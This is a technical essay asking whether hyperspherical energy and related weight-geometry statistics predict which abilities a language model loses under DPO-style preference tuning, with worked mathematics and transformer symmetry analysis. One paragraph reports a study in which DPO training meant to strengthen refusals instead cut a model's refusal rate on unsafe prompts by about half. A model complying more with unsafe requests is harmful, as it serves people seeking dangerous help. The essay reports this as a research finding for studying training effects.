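# Do geometric invariants of weight matrices track which capabilities survive alignment finetuning?

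## What does it mean to say that abilities are held in the angles between weights?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text. It gets most of its knowledge from initial training on a very large body of text. Its developers then adjust its weights, the billions of numbers inside the network, so that it answers in ways people prefer. This later step, called alignment finetuning, can weaken abilities the model already had, some much more than others. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) tuned a model with 4 billion weights on preferences about company filings and then tested it on three tasks. Accuracy fell by 0.55 percentage points at pulling fields out of a passage, 3.52 points at writing structured tool calls, and 30 points at sorting queries into five categories.

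Nobody can test every ability a model has, so it would be useful to see such damage in the weights themselves. Some researchers think the angles between weight vectors are the place to look. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2023), who worked with image generators, supposed in *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning* that what a network knows depends heavily on the angles between its neurons' weight vectors. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to preference tuning of language models in *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*. Statistics of these angles are geometric invariants, which are quantities computed from a weight matrix that stay the same under a stated set of transformations, in this case rotations.

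### Neuron vectors and hyperspherical energy

A layer of a network takes in a list of $d$ numbers, $x$, and multiplies it by a matrix to give a list of $n$ numbers, $z$. Each output number has its own $d$ weights, and those weights form a vector in the layer's input space, the neuron vector. The convention here is that neuron vectors are the columns of $W$, so that

$$z = W^\top x, \qquad z_i = \|w_i\|\,\|x\|\cos(\text{angle between } w_i \text{ and } x).$$

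A neuron vector's direction determines which inputs the neuron responds to, and its length determines how strongly. Dividing each vector by its length turns the layer into $n$ points on a sphere of radius one (a hypersphere, when $d$ is larger than three). Neurons whose points are close together respond to nearly the same inputs.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Learning towards Minimum Hyperspherical Energy*, wanted one number for how crowded those points are. They took it from the Thomson problem in physics, which asks how electrons that repel one another should sit on a sphere to have the least potential energy. With $\hat w_i$ for a neuron vector scaled to length one, the hyperspherical energy is

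$$\mathrm{HE}(W) = \sum_{i \neq j} \|\hat w_i - \hat w_j\|^{-1}.$$

The sum runs over ordered pairs, so each pair counts twice. Two vectors at 90 degrees are 1.414 apart, so the inverse distance is 0.707 and the energy is twice that, 1.41. At 45 degrees the distance shrinks to 0.765 and the energy rises to 2.61. The energy grows without limit as the angle approaches zero.

Liu and colleagues interpret high energy as a sign that many neurons are redundant. Their definition allows other powers of the distance, but Qiu's and Yang's groups use the inverse first power. When Liu and colleagues add the energy to a training loss, they divide it by $n(n-1)$, the number of ordered pairs, so that a wide layer doesn't have a larger total than a narrow one just because it has more pairs.

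Rotating all the neuron vectors together by the same rotation $R$ does not change the energy. *Orthogonal Over-Parameterized Training* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) proves this in two lines. Rotation preserves distances, so $\|R\hat w_i - R\hat w_j\| = \|\hat w_i - \hat w_j\|$ for every pair, and every term of the sum is unchanged. Stretching a neuron vector has no effect on the energy either, because the scaling step discards length. Rotation does change the layer's output, which becomes $(RW)^\top x = W^\top(R^\top x)$, the output the old layer would have given for the rotated input $R^\top x$. A layer can therefore learn something new while every angle between its neuron vectors stays fixed, and orthogonal finetuning, the method of Qiu's group, depends on this.

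Papers disagree about whether neurons are rows or columns, and a reader who compares their numbers has to check. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, use rows. An earlier version of the preference-tuning work, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization*, defines neurons as columns but then writes the layer as $Wx$ without the transpose, and under that formula it is the rows that produce the outputs. The 2025 version has the transpose. This is more than a matter of notation. Take

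$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its columns, (2, 0) and (1, 1), are 45 degrees apart, which gives an energy of 2.61. Its rows, (2, 1) and (0, 1), are about 63 degrees apart, which gives 1.90.

### The Gram matrix and singular values

Energy boils a layer down to a single number. The Gram matrix keeps much more: it is the table of all inner products between neuron vectors, $G = W^\top W$. For the matrix above,

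$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal holds the squared lengths (4 and 2). Dividing the off-diagonal entry, 2, by the product of the lengths gives the cosine of the angle, $2/\sqrt{4 \times 2} = 0.707$, so the angle is 45 degrees. We can compute the energy from $G$, but not $G$ from the energy. Applying the same rotation $R$ to every column of $W$ leaves $G$ unchanged too, since $(RW)^\top(RW) = W^\top R^\top R W = W^\top W$.

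Singular values describe how the same layer stretches its inputs. Every matrix stretches some input direction the most, a perpendicular direction the next most, and so on. The stretching factors are the singular values, and the corresponding input and output directions are the singular vectors. The singular values are also the square roots of the eigenvalues of $G$, which are $3 \pm \sqrt 5$ here, so the singular values are about 2.29 and 0.87. An input of length one comes out 2.29 long if it lies along (0.97, 0.23) and 0.87 long if it lies along (−0.23, 0.97). Unlike energy, singular values do not depend on the choice between rows and columns. Rotating all the neuron vectors together rotates the input directions but does not change the singular values or the output directions.

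### Preference tuning and DPO

Preference tuning usually starts from a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating sample answers. People, or another model, compare two answers to a prompt $x$ and mark one as chosen ($y_w$) and the other as rejected ($y_l$). The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a separate reward model to these comparisons. It then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly under the reward model, after subtracting a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution over outputs is from another, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the tuned model closer to the reference model.

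Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the reward model, and their method goes by the initials DPO. The model that best solves the older problem for a reward $r$ has a known form, $\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. In the usual model of human choice, the chance that a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference between two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels and leaves a loss that needs only the two language models:

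$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)\big], \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\rho(y)$ is the probability that model gives answer $y$ divided by the probability the reference model gives it, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula has no KL term, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that it imposes the KL constraint implicitly, through the reference model.

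A smaller $\beta$ pushes the model much further from its reference. At the start of training the two are identical and $\sigma$ gives 0.5. For $\sigma$ to reach 0.9, the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one must grow by a factor of $9^{1/\beta}$. That factor is about 1,500 at $\beta = 0.3$ and about 3.5 billion at $\beta = 0.1$, the two settings Yang and colleagues compare.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. The gap widens if the chosen answer becomes more likely, but it also widens if both become less likely and the rejected one falls faster. Yang and colleagues attribute the tendency to suppress rejected answers to the fact that the chosen answer's probability cannot exceed one, while the rejected answer's can keep falling toward zero. This is probably not the whole explanation, because a 200-token answer with an average probability of one half per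 token has a log-probability of about −139, which could rise by far more than the 22 units that $\beta = 0.1$ requires in the example above. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) adds that the logarithm is steepest near zero, which magnifies the effect of lowering the rejected answer's probability.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answer even when a model is trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they taught OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. In a more realistic experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals cut its refusal rate on unsafe prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drop in probability also tends to persist. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of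 DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three.

A common remedy is to add a term that rewards the model for keeping the chosen answer likely. Yuan used such a term with a version of DPO that averages over answer length, and the chosen answers stayed roughly as likely as before. At least 96% of the growth in the gap between chosen and rejected answers then came from making the rejected answers less likely. The model's score on the sorting task still fell by 30 points, and Yuan does not claim to know which part of the training caused the drop.

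### What there is to lose

Retention is how much of its earlier performance a model keeps on tasks it was not being tuned for. Researchers usually measure it by comparing average accuracy before and after tuning, but this can hide losses. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right before tuning, then loses ten of those answers and gains ten others, its accuracy is still 70%. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) count the answers that change from right to wrong in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) uses the same count because it can't be calculated from accuracy before and after tuning.

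On multiple-choice tests, some flips happen because the model first guessed right and later guessed wrong. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions where this happens as $\frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}(1-a_{\text{post}})$, where $a$ is accuracy and $k$ is the number of options. In the example, which has four options, this share is 3%, so about 7% of the questions count as forgotten. The correction assumes that a model guesses evenly among the options whenever it does not know the answer, which is a rough approximation.

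Even a corrected flip does not necessarily mean that the model has lost the knowledge from its weights. The model may still have it but fail to produce it under that prompt, as Harmon and colleagues acknowledge, or the scoring may be wrong. Partway through Yuan's training, extraction accuracy was 62% under strict string matching, but 99% when the scorer accepted "1" as well as "Item 1".

Diversity is how much a model's answers vary, either when it answers one prompt repeatedly or from one prompt to another. A common measure is Distinct-n, the number of different n-word sequences in a text divided by the total number of such sequences. "The cat saw the dog" has five words, four of them different, so its Distinct-1 is 0.8. Yang and colleagues combine the scores for sequences of one to four words. Longer texts repeat common words more often and so score lower, which complicates comparisons when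 the tuning method also makes answers longer.

The results also depend on which aspect of diversity is measured. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), a Llama summarisation model had a syntactic diversity of 0.86 with supervised finetuning only and 0.75 with DPO. Semantic diversity fell by nearly half, from 0.46 to 0.24.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes the standard measure, expected calibration error, which groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. If a model is 90% confident on 100 questions and gets 70 right, and 60% confident on another 100 and gets 60 right, the error is half of 0.20 plus half of zero, or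 0.10. Calibration and accuracy can change separately, so a model may keep all its answers while its confidence becomes a less reliable guide to which ones are right.

### Three strengths of the claim

"Abilities are held in the angles" can mean several things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest reading is that an angle statistic changes when abilities are lost. Yang and colleagues report a pattern like this, in which energy rose after DPO in the layers they examined. But almost any training moves the angles a little, so a change is informative only if it is smaller in runs that preserved the abilities.

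A stronger reading is that the statistic predicts how much is lost. Liu and colleagues argue for this by editing a model's stored facts in batches and comparing the energy with the success of the edits. A useful predictor should work on models it was not fitted to and beat simpler measures, such as the distance the weights have moved. In Yuan's results, sorting collapsed while extraction survived, and a single number for the whole network cannot show that difference. Separate numbers for each layer might, but only if the two abilities depend on different layers.

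The strongest reading is causal, meaning that holding the statistic fixed prevents the loss of abilities. Both Qiu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues base training methods on this reading. It is hard to test because a method that fixes the angles also restricts much else. The method Yang and colleagues propose trains about 0.015% as many parameters as ordinary DPO, and a model that can change so little might keep its old abilities for that reason alone. A fair test needs a comparison method that is equally restricted but lets the angles change.

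## What does the energy of points on a sphere measure?

Hyperspherical energy rises when neuron vectors crowd together, which can happen in different ways. The vectors may all lean slightly towards one direction, they may concentrate in a few dimensions, or two of them may almost coincide while the rest stay well apart. When the energy rises after preference tuning, it would be useful to know which of these happened. Mathematicians have studied such energies for over a century, and their results, together with a short calculation, show how much each kind of crowding raises the energy.

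### From electrons to Riesz energies

J. J. Thomson posed the electron problem in 1904, in connection with a model of the atom. Small cases have simple solutions. Two electrons settle at opposite poles, three form an equilateral triangle on the equator, and four form a regular tetrahedron. Thomson did not expect much beyond these small cases. In *Experimental study of energy-minimizing point configurations on spheres*, Ballinger, Blekherman and colleagues (2008) quote an 1897 remark that for many particles "a general mathematical investigation is scarcely possible".

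Even for five electrons, it is hard to prove which arrangement has the lowest energy. The answer is a triangular bipyramid, with one point at each pole and three spaced evenly around the equator. Its energy, counting each pair twice, is 12.95. A square pyramid, with one point at the pole and four in a ring at the right height, has an energy of 12.97. The energies differ by only 0.14%, although the shapes are very different. Ruling out every other arrangement took a computer-assisted proof.

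The Riesz energy generalises Thomson's by allowing any power of the distance:

$$E_s = \sum_{i\neq j}\|\hat w_i-\hat w_j\|^{-s}.$$

Thomson's problem and hyperspherical energy, as the finetuning papers use it, are both the case $s=1$. A larger exponent puts more weight on the closest pairs, and in the limit only the smallest distance matters. For negative exponents, the energy conventionally has a minus sign in front, so minimising it at $s=-1$ maximises the sum of all distances.

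With five points, the best shape depends on the exponent. *The Phase Transition in 5 Point Energy Minimization* (2016) proves that the bi-pyramid is the unique optimum for exponents between −2 and about 15.048 (except zero, where the energy is constant), and that a square pyramid is optimal just above that range. Melnyk, Knop and Smith conjectured this switch in 1977 from numerical work, and Schwartz gives a later proof in *Divide and Conquer* (2023). In the limit of very large exponents, the bi-pyramid ties with a pyramid whose base lies on the equator, since both achieve the largest possible minimum distance between points, $\sqrt 2$ (*"Magic" numbers in Smale's 7th problem*, 2013).

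### When the exponent does not matter

Some arrangements minimise the energy for every exponent. Cohn and Kumar (2006), in *Universally optimal distribution of points on spheres*, call an arrangement universally optimal if it minimises the energy for every completely monotonic function of squared distance. These functions, which include all inverse powers, are never negative, fall with distance, and have successive derivatives that alternate in sign.

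The case that matters most for neural networks is also the easiest. If there are at most $d+1$ points in $d$ dimensions, the universal optimum is the regular simplex, in which every pair is equally far apart (a triangle, a tetrahedron and so on upwards). Cohn and Kumar prove this in half a page. Write $f(r)$ for the energy of a pair at squared distance $r$, and $r_0 = 2n/(n-1)$ for the squared distance between points of the simplex. A convex curve lies on or above its tangent lines, so

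$$f(r) \ge f(r_0) + f'(r_0)(r-r_0).$$

We now sum this bound over all ordered pairs. The squared distances add up to $2n^2-2\|v\|^2$, where $v=\sum_i \hat w_i$ is the sum of the unit vectors. This total is at most $2n^2$, which the simplex attains. Because $f'(r_0)$ is negative, a smaller total raises the bound, so no arrangement has less energy than $n(n-1)f(r_0)$, the energy of the simplex.

For a layer with no more neurons than inputs, the lowest-energy arrangement is the same simplex whichever exponent a researcher picks. Its neurons are very close to being at right angles to each other. With 4,096 neurons, the angle between any two is 90.014 degrees.

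When a layer has more neurons than inputs, the arrangement with the least energy can depend on the exponent. Cohn and Kumar show that no universal optimum exists for any number of points strictly between $d+1$ and $2d$. For example, six points in four dimensions can form two equilateral triangles in perpendicular planes, or a tetrahedron with a pair of opposite points perpendicular to it. The triangles have slightly less energy at exponent 1 (19.656 against 19.662), the two arrangements tie exactly at exponent 2, and the tetrahedron and pair have less energy at exponent 3.

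At exactly $2d$ points, there is again a universal optimum, the cross polytope, which has a point at each end of $d$ perpendicular axes. Other universal optima seem to be rare. Ballinger and colleagues searched 812 combinations of dimension and number of points, up to 64 points, with at least 1,000 random starts each, and found two new candidates. In 4,096 dimensions, their list of known universal optima has only simplices and the cross polytope. So for most wide layers, "the minimum-energy arrangement" is probably not well defined without a specified exponent.

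The exponent 1 also has less to do with physics than the electron story suggests. Cohn and Kumar note that the natural generalisation of electrical energy to $d$ dimensions uses the exponent $d-2$, which equals 1 only in three dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions it would be 4,094, so a pair of vectors 89.1 degrees apart would contribute about $10^{14}$ times as much as a perpendicular pair, and the closest few pairs would dominate the total. Hyperspherical energy with exponent 1 depends much less on the closest pairs and is closer to an average over all pairs.

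### The frame potential

Benedetto and Fickus proposed a different energy in 2003. Their frame potential adds up the squared cosines between all pairs of unit vectors, including each vector with itself:

$$\mathrm{FP} = \sum_{i,j}\cos^2\theta_{ij} = \|\hat W^\top \hat W\|_F^2 = \sum_k \hat\sigma_k^4 .$$

Here $\hat W$ is the weight matrix after scaling each neuron vector to length one, $\hat\sigma_k$ are its singular values, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The last step holds because the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are the squared singular values, and the squared entries of a symmetric matrix have the same sum as its squared eigenvalues.

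The minimum is known exactly. Mixon, Needham and colleagues (2021), in *Three proofs of the Benedetto-Fickus theorem*, get the bound by expanding a quantity that cannot be negative:

$$0 \le \Big\|\hat W\hat W^\top - \tfrac nd I\Big\|_F^2 = \mathrm{FP} - \frac{n^2}{d}.$$

When there are at least as many vectors as dimensions, the minimum is $n^2/d$. The arrangements that reach it are unit norm tight frames, sets of unit vectors that cover every direction of the space equally. A layer with such neuron vectors multiplies the length of every input by $\sqrt{n/d}$. With fewer vectors than dimensions, the minimum is $n$, and only mutually perpendicular vectors reach it.

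The frame potential is also easy to minimise because every local minimum is a global one, as Benedetto and Fickus proved. *A short proof for the characterisation of tight frames* (2014) gives a compact argument for real vectors, which is the case that applies to network weights. Electrical energies can have local minima that are not global. According to Cohn and Kumar, more than 90% of simulations that start with 24 random points in four dimensions, at exponent 2, should stop at an energy of 334.096. The best known arrangement is a different one, with an energy of 334. For 120 points in the same space and at the same exponent, experiments suggest more than five thousand distinct local minima.

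The frame potential does not detect duplicate vectors. If each vector in a perpendicular set of $d$ vectors is used twice, the result is a tight frame, so its frame potential is as low as possible for $2d$ vectors, but its hyperspherical energy is infinite. Flipping the sign of one vector in each duplicate pair gives the cross polytope, which has the same frame potential and the lowest possible hyperspherical energy. The frame potential is unchanged because it squares the cosine, which removes the sign, whereas hyperspherical energy treats opposite vectors as the best-separated pair.

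### What the energy adds up in high dimension

Hyperspherical energy and the frame potential turn out to be closely related when most vectors are nearly perpendicular, as random vectors in thousands of dimensions are. If $t$ is the cosine between two unit vectors, their squared distance is $2-2t$, and the inverse distance expands as

$$(2-2t)^{-1/2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\Big(1+\frac t2+\frac{3t^2}{8}+\dots\Big).$$

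To get the energy, add this over all ordered pairs. The constant term gives $n(n-1)$. For the first power of $t$, expand the squared length of the vector sum: $\|v\|^2$ contains a 1 for each vector paired with itself and a cosine for every other ordered pair, so the cosines add up to $\|v\|^2-n$. For the second power, the squared cosines add up to the frame potential minus its diagonal, $\sum_k\hat\sigma_k^4-n$. Together,

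$$\mathrm{HE} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\Big[\,n(n-1)+\tfrac12\big(\|v\|^2-n\big)+\tfrac38\Big(\sum_k\hat\sigma_k^4-n\Big)\Big].$$

The first bracketed quantity is a constant that depends only on the number of neurons. The term in $\|v\|^2$ measures how strongly the neuron vectors point, on average, in a shared direction. The last term depends on the singular values of $\hat W$. Their squares always add up to $n$, so the sum of their fourth powers is small when the layer stretches all directions about equally and large when a few directions dominate. So as long as no two neurons are close, hyperspherical energy mostly measures how strongly the neurons share a direction and how uneven the singular values are.

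These are the singular values of the normalised matrix. The singular values of the raw weights also depend on the lengths of the neuron vectors, which do not affect the energy, so one spectrum can change without the other.

For a general Riesz exponent $s$, the coefficients $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac38$ become $s/2$ and $s(s+2)/8$. Raising $s$ from 1 to 2 makes both coefficients 1. The total still combines the same two quantities, in somewhat different proportions, so a modest change of exponent shouldn't matter much for a layer with nearly perpendicular neurons.

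The approximation is good when vectors are about 90 degrees apart and gets worse as they get closer. It is 0.2% too low at 80 degrees, 5% at 60 degrees, and 17% at 45 degrees. At one degree, the formula gives 1.33, while the true inverse distance is 57.3. Near-duplicate vectors therefore add energy that neither the mean direction nor the singular values account for.

### A layer with 4,096 neurons and 4,096 inputs

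Square layers with 4,096 neurons occur in language models with around 8 billion weights. If all 4,096 neuron vectors were perpendicular, the energy would be $4096\times4095/\sqrt2$, or about 11.86 million. The simplex arrangement has the lowest possible energy, only 1,448 units (0.012%) less.

Random vectors have an energy just as close to the value for all-perpendicular vectors, but above it. In their work on orthogonal over-parameterized training, Liu and colleagues note that common initialisation schemes draw each weight from a bell curve centred on zero, and prove that the neuron vectors then point in uniformly random directions. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two such vectors is typically about 1/64 in size, so most angles are within a degree of 90. The closest of the 8.4 million pairs is usually about 85 degrees apart. Positive and negative cosines cancel on average, so the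 mean-direction term contributes nothing, but the average squared cosine of $1/4096$ raises the energy by a fraction $3/(8\times4096)$, or 0.009%. This increase is 1,086 units, while the energy differs between random draws by only about 32 units.

The table sets some other arrangements against the perpendicular one. The last two rows are invented cases, worked out below.

| 4,096 unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions | Energy relative to all-perpendicular | Share of total |
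|---|---|---|
| Regular simplex | −1,448 | −0.012% |
| Random directions | +1,086 | +0.009% |
| Perpendicular, except one pair 1° apart | +113 | +0.001% |
| Perpendicular, except one pair 0.1° apart | +1,144 | +0.010% |
| Every pair 88.6° apart | +146,000 | +1.2% |
| The same, with half the vectors reversed | +2,600 | +0.02% |

A single pair of neurons 0.1 degrees apart adds more energy than replacing a perfectly perpendicular layer with a random one. A pair one degree apart adds as much as raising all 8.4 million cosines by 0.00002 each. Two neurons that close would be nearly interchangeable, and whether trained layers contain such pairs has to be measured. A researcher can't tell from the total energy alone whether it changed because of one pair or because of a slight shift in all the pairs.

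Trained matrices are not random, and they may well lie further out than the random row of the table. The best hint comes from *Reparameterized LLM Training via Orthogonal Equivalence Transformation* (Qiu, Buchholz and colleagues, 2025), in which some singular values of one language model weight matrix grew large during ordinary training. These singular values were computed from the raw weights, so part of the growth could come from longer neuron vectors rather than changed angles.

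Suppose that the largest singular value of the normalised matrix rises to 10, compared with about 2 in a random layer, while the others stay equal. This can happen if every neuron leans slightly in the same direction, so that every pair is 88.6 degrees apart. The energy then rises by 146,000 units, more than a hundred times the gap between random and perpendicular vectors. Nearly all of this increase comes from the mean-direction term. Reversing half of the neurons cuts the increase to 2,600 units without changing the singular values.

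This sensitivity to sign is a problem for interpreting high energy as redundancy. Before any nonlinearity, a neuron and its negation are as redundant as two copies of one neuron, because their outputs differ only in sign. Yet hyperspherical energy is very high for the two copies and low for the neuron and its negation. Where the next layer can exactly undo a neuron's sign reversal, the reversal changes the energy without changing the network's outputs.

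The size of the constant term also makes published percentage changes in the total energy hard to interpret without the number of neurons. In a square layer of this size, a change of 0.01% is about as large as the whole difference between random and perpendicular neurons.

### What one number leaves out

Up to rotation, the arrangement of 4,096 unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions has 8,386,560 degrees of freedom, one for each pair. Fixing the energy removes only one of them, so a layer can change a lot without changing its energy. Different changes can also cancel. For example, if a random layer lost its mean direction entirely, its energy would fall by about 1,450 units, and moving one pair of neurons to 0.08 degrees apart would restore it.

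Two clearly different arrangements can have almost the same energy. Cohn and Kumar describe two sets of ten points in four dimensions. One consists of the midpoints of the edges of a regular simplex, and the other of the vertices of two regular pentagons in perpendicular planes. The closest neighbours are 80.4 degrees apart in the first set and 72 degrees in the second. The vectors in each set sum to zero and form a tight frame, so the second-order formula gives exactly the same value for both. The true energies are 62.91 and 62.88.

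An alternative to one sum is to keep all the angles as an unlabelled list. Boutin and Kemper, in *On Reconstructing n-Point Configurations from the Distribution of Distances or Areas*, studied this for points that can lie anywhere in space. They show that for $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, with $n$ at most 3 or at least $d+2$, the list of all pairwise distances determines almost all arrangements up to rotation, reflection, shifting and relabelling, even without a record of which distance belongs to which pair. This is because distances between many points in few dimensions have to satisfy certain equations, and shuffling the distances among the pairs usually breaks them.

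A square layer falls outside this range. With between 4 and $d+1$ points there are no such equations, and Boutin and Kemper expect the list to be insufficient for most arrangements. For example, four unit vectors in four dimensions can form three 60-degree angles and three 90-degree angles in two ways. In the first, the 60-degree angles are all among three of the vectors, and the fourth is perpendicular to them. In the second, one vector is at 60 degrees to each of the other three, which are mutually perpendicular. Both arrangements have the same list of angles, energy (10.24), length of the vector sum and frame potential. But the smallest singular value is 0.71 in the first and 0.37 in the second, so the two layers would transform some inputs quite differently.

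Wide layers satisfy the condition $n\ge d+2$, but the theorem still may not apply to them. It covers almost all arrangements of points that can lie anywhere in space, while neuron vectors scaled to length one all lie on a sphere. Arrangements on a sphere make up a vanishingly small part of all arrangements, so the theorem's exceptions could in principle include every one of them. Some version of the result seems likely to hold on the sphere too, but this theorem does not establish it.

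One result in Boutin and Kemper's *Which Point Configurations are Determined by the Distribution of their Pairwise Distances?* does cover points on a sphere, because it holds for every arrangement. If two arrangements have the same list of distances and are close enough to each other, they must have the same shape. Finetuning usually moves weights only a little, but nobody knows how close is close enough, and the answer varies from one arrangement to another. In a random layer, where over eight million distances fall within a narrow range, the maximum allowed change is probably far smaller than a typical finetuning step.

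Keeping the labels removes these difficulties. If every numbered pair of vectors has the same inner product before and after, a single rotation or reflection carries one set onto the other, regardless of how many points there are or whether they lie on a sphere. The labelled table of these inner products is the Gram matrix. Orthogonal finetuning preserves the whole matrix, which is a much stronger constraint than preserving the energy. Success with orthogonal finetuning is therefore weak evidence about energy in particular, because the method also preserves every other function of the angles.

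### Low energy or unchanged energy?

Older work on training networks from scratch treats low energy as good in itself, while the finetuning work aims to preserve the pretrained model's energy, whatever its value. These views are easy to confuse, but they conflict when finetuning lowers a layer's energy, which is an improvement under the first view and a warning sign under the second.

Low energy can't be a sign of knowledge, because an untrained network has it before it can do anything. Liu and colleagues call the expected energy of random neurons minimal. This is only approximately true in a finite layer, since neurons arranged as a simplex have lower energy, and they also propose lowering the energy of the random weights further before training. But the energy of a freshly initialised layer is already within about 0.02% of the minimum.

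Their training method draws the neuron vectors of a layer at random, freezes them, and trains only a rotation that they all share (the output layer trains as usual). The angles between neurons in a frozen layer therefore keep their random starting values. The networks still learn, and Liu and colleagues report that they generalise better than conventionally trained ones. What these networks learn must be stored in the rotations and the output layer, not in the angles between neurons of the same layer.

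This means that knowledge need not be stored in the angles, and that a model can learn a great deal through a rotation, which leaves the energy unchanged. A rotation could presumably also destroy a great deal of knowledge without changing the energy. The idea could still hold for ordinary pretrained models, where training is free to put information into the angles and later layers may come to depend on it.

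Qiu and colleagues, however, found that a shared rotation works well for finetuning but is too restrictive for pretraining a language model. They instead multiplied the random starting matrix by a trainable orthogonal matrix on each side, which preserves the singular values of the raw weights but lets the angles between neurons change. With the same number of trainable parameters, this gave better pretraining results than rotation alone. Changing the angles therefore seems to help a model acquire knowledge. The level of the energy can't explain the improvement, because their random starting matrices keep it low under both methods.

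For retention, then, it is sensible to measure the change from the reference model in either direction, which doesn't require justifying the pretrained value as an ideal. A change in total energy is hard to interpret by itself, and an unchanged total is even weaker evidence. It would be easy to also report the length of the vector sum, the sum of fourth powers and the smallest angles separately for each layer. These would help distinguish a rise in energy after DPO caused by two neurons coming to point in nearly the same direction from one caused by the whole layer shifting toward a common direction.

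## Which weight statistics can change while the network computes the same thing?

Comparing a statistic between a tuned model and its reference model helps only if changes in the statistic are related to what the network computes. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all large language models, allow many function-preserving changes, which alter the weights without affecting any output. If such a change alters the statistic, two models with the same abilities can have different values of it.

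### Where one matrix can undo what another does

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or part of a word). Each layer reads from this list and adds to it. A layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately.

In the feed-forward block, one matrix computes several thousand hidden units, a nonlinear function acts on each unit, and another matrix combines the results. Swapping two hidden units doesn't change the block's output as long as the corresponding weights in the second matrix are swapped too. The swap also leaves the energy of both matrices unchanged.

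Rescaling works only with some nonlinear functions. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so doubling a unit's input doubles its output, and halving the unit's outgoing weights restores the original result. This doesn't work with the smoother GELU function, which gives 0.84 for an input of 1 but 1.95 for an input of 2. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) lists the pairs of matrices in a transformer that can be rescaled in opposite directions without changing the output, including a pair in SwiGLU, the feed-forward design in Llama and many other recent models. SwiGLU multiplies two sets of hidden units together, and only one set (the gate) passes through a nonlinear function. The other set comes from the "up" matrix, whose weights can grow while those of the "down" matrix after it shrink by the same factor.

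Stretching neuron vectors in the up matrix does not change that matrix's energy, which does not depend on their length, but it can change the energy of the down matrix. Suppose two neuron vectors in the down matrix are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. If stretching triples the value of the second hidden unit, the weights that multiply it must shrink to a third to keep the output the same. The two vectors become (1, ⅓) and (1, −⅓), which are only 37 degrees apart.

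The up path is linear, so the factor can also be negative. The up matrix of a SwiGLU model therefore allows the sign reversals that can greatly lower a layer's energy, as shown earlier.

Attention blocks allow much more. Each block has several heads, and each head uses four matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much weight each token gets, the value matrix computes what to take from it, and the output matrix writes the weighted average back to the residual stream. If token $j$ gets weight $p_j$, the head adds

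$$W_O^\top\sum_j p_j\,W_V^\top x_j=(W_VW_O)^\top\sum_j p_j\,x_j .$$

The value and output matrices affect the network's output only through their product. We can insert any invertible matrix $C$ and its inverse between them without changing that output, since $(W_VC)(C^{-1}W_O)=W_VW_O$. In the original transformer, the same is true of the query and key matrices, because the attention score between tokens $m$ and $n$ is $x_m^\top W_QW_K^\top x_n$.

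For that original design, inserting such matrices and reordering whole heads are the only changes to an attention block that preserve its function, apart from exceptional weight settings. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to rotary position embeddings, which most current models use to encode word order. A rotary embedding splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. For tokens at positions $m$ and $n$, this puts a rotation $R_{m-n}$ between $W_Q$ and $W_K^\top$, so an inserted matrix cancels only if it commutes with all these rotations. That leaves one rotation angle and one scale factor per pair. For a head with 128 dimensions, the number of free parameters in the matrix inserted between queries and keys falls from 16,384 to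 128. The matrix inserted between the value and output matrices keeps all 16,384, because there is no rotation between them.

Many models also save memory by having several query heads share one key head and one value head. Heads that share must also use the same inserted matrix. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts $GD$ free numbers between queries and keys in a layer with both features and $G$ key heads of dimension $D$, compared with $HD^2$ in a layer with $H$ heads and neither feature. With the sizes in Llama-3-8B (32 query heads, 8 key-value heads, 128 dimensions), these counts are 1,024 and 524,288. Between values and outputs, the layer with both features still has $8 \times 128^2 = 131{,}072$ free numbers.

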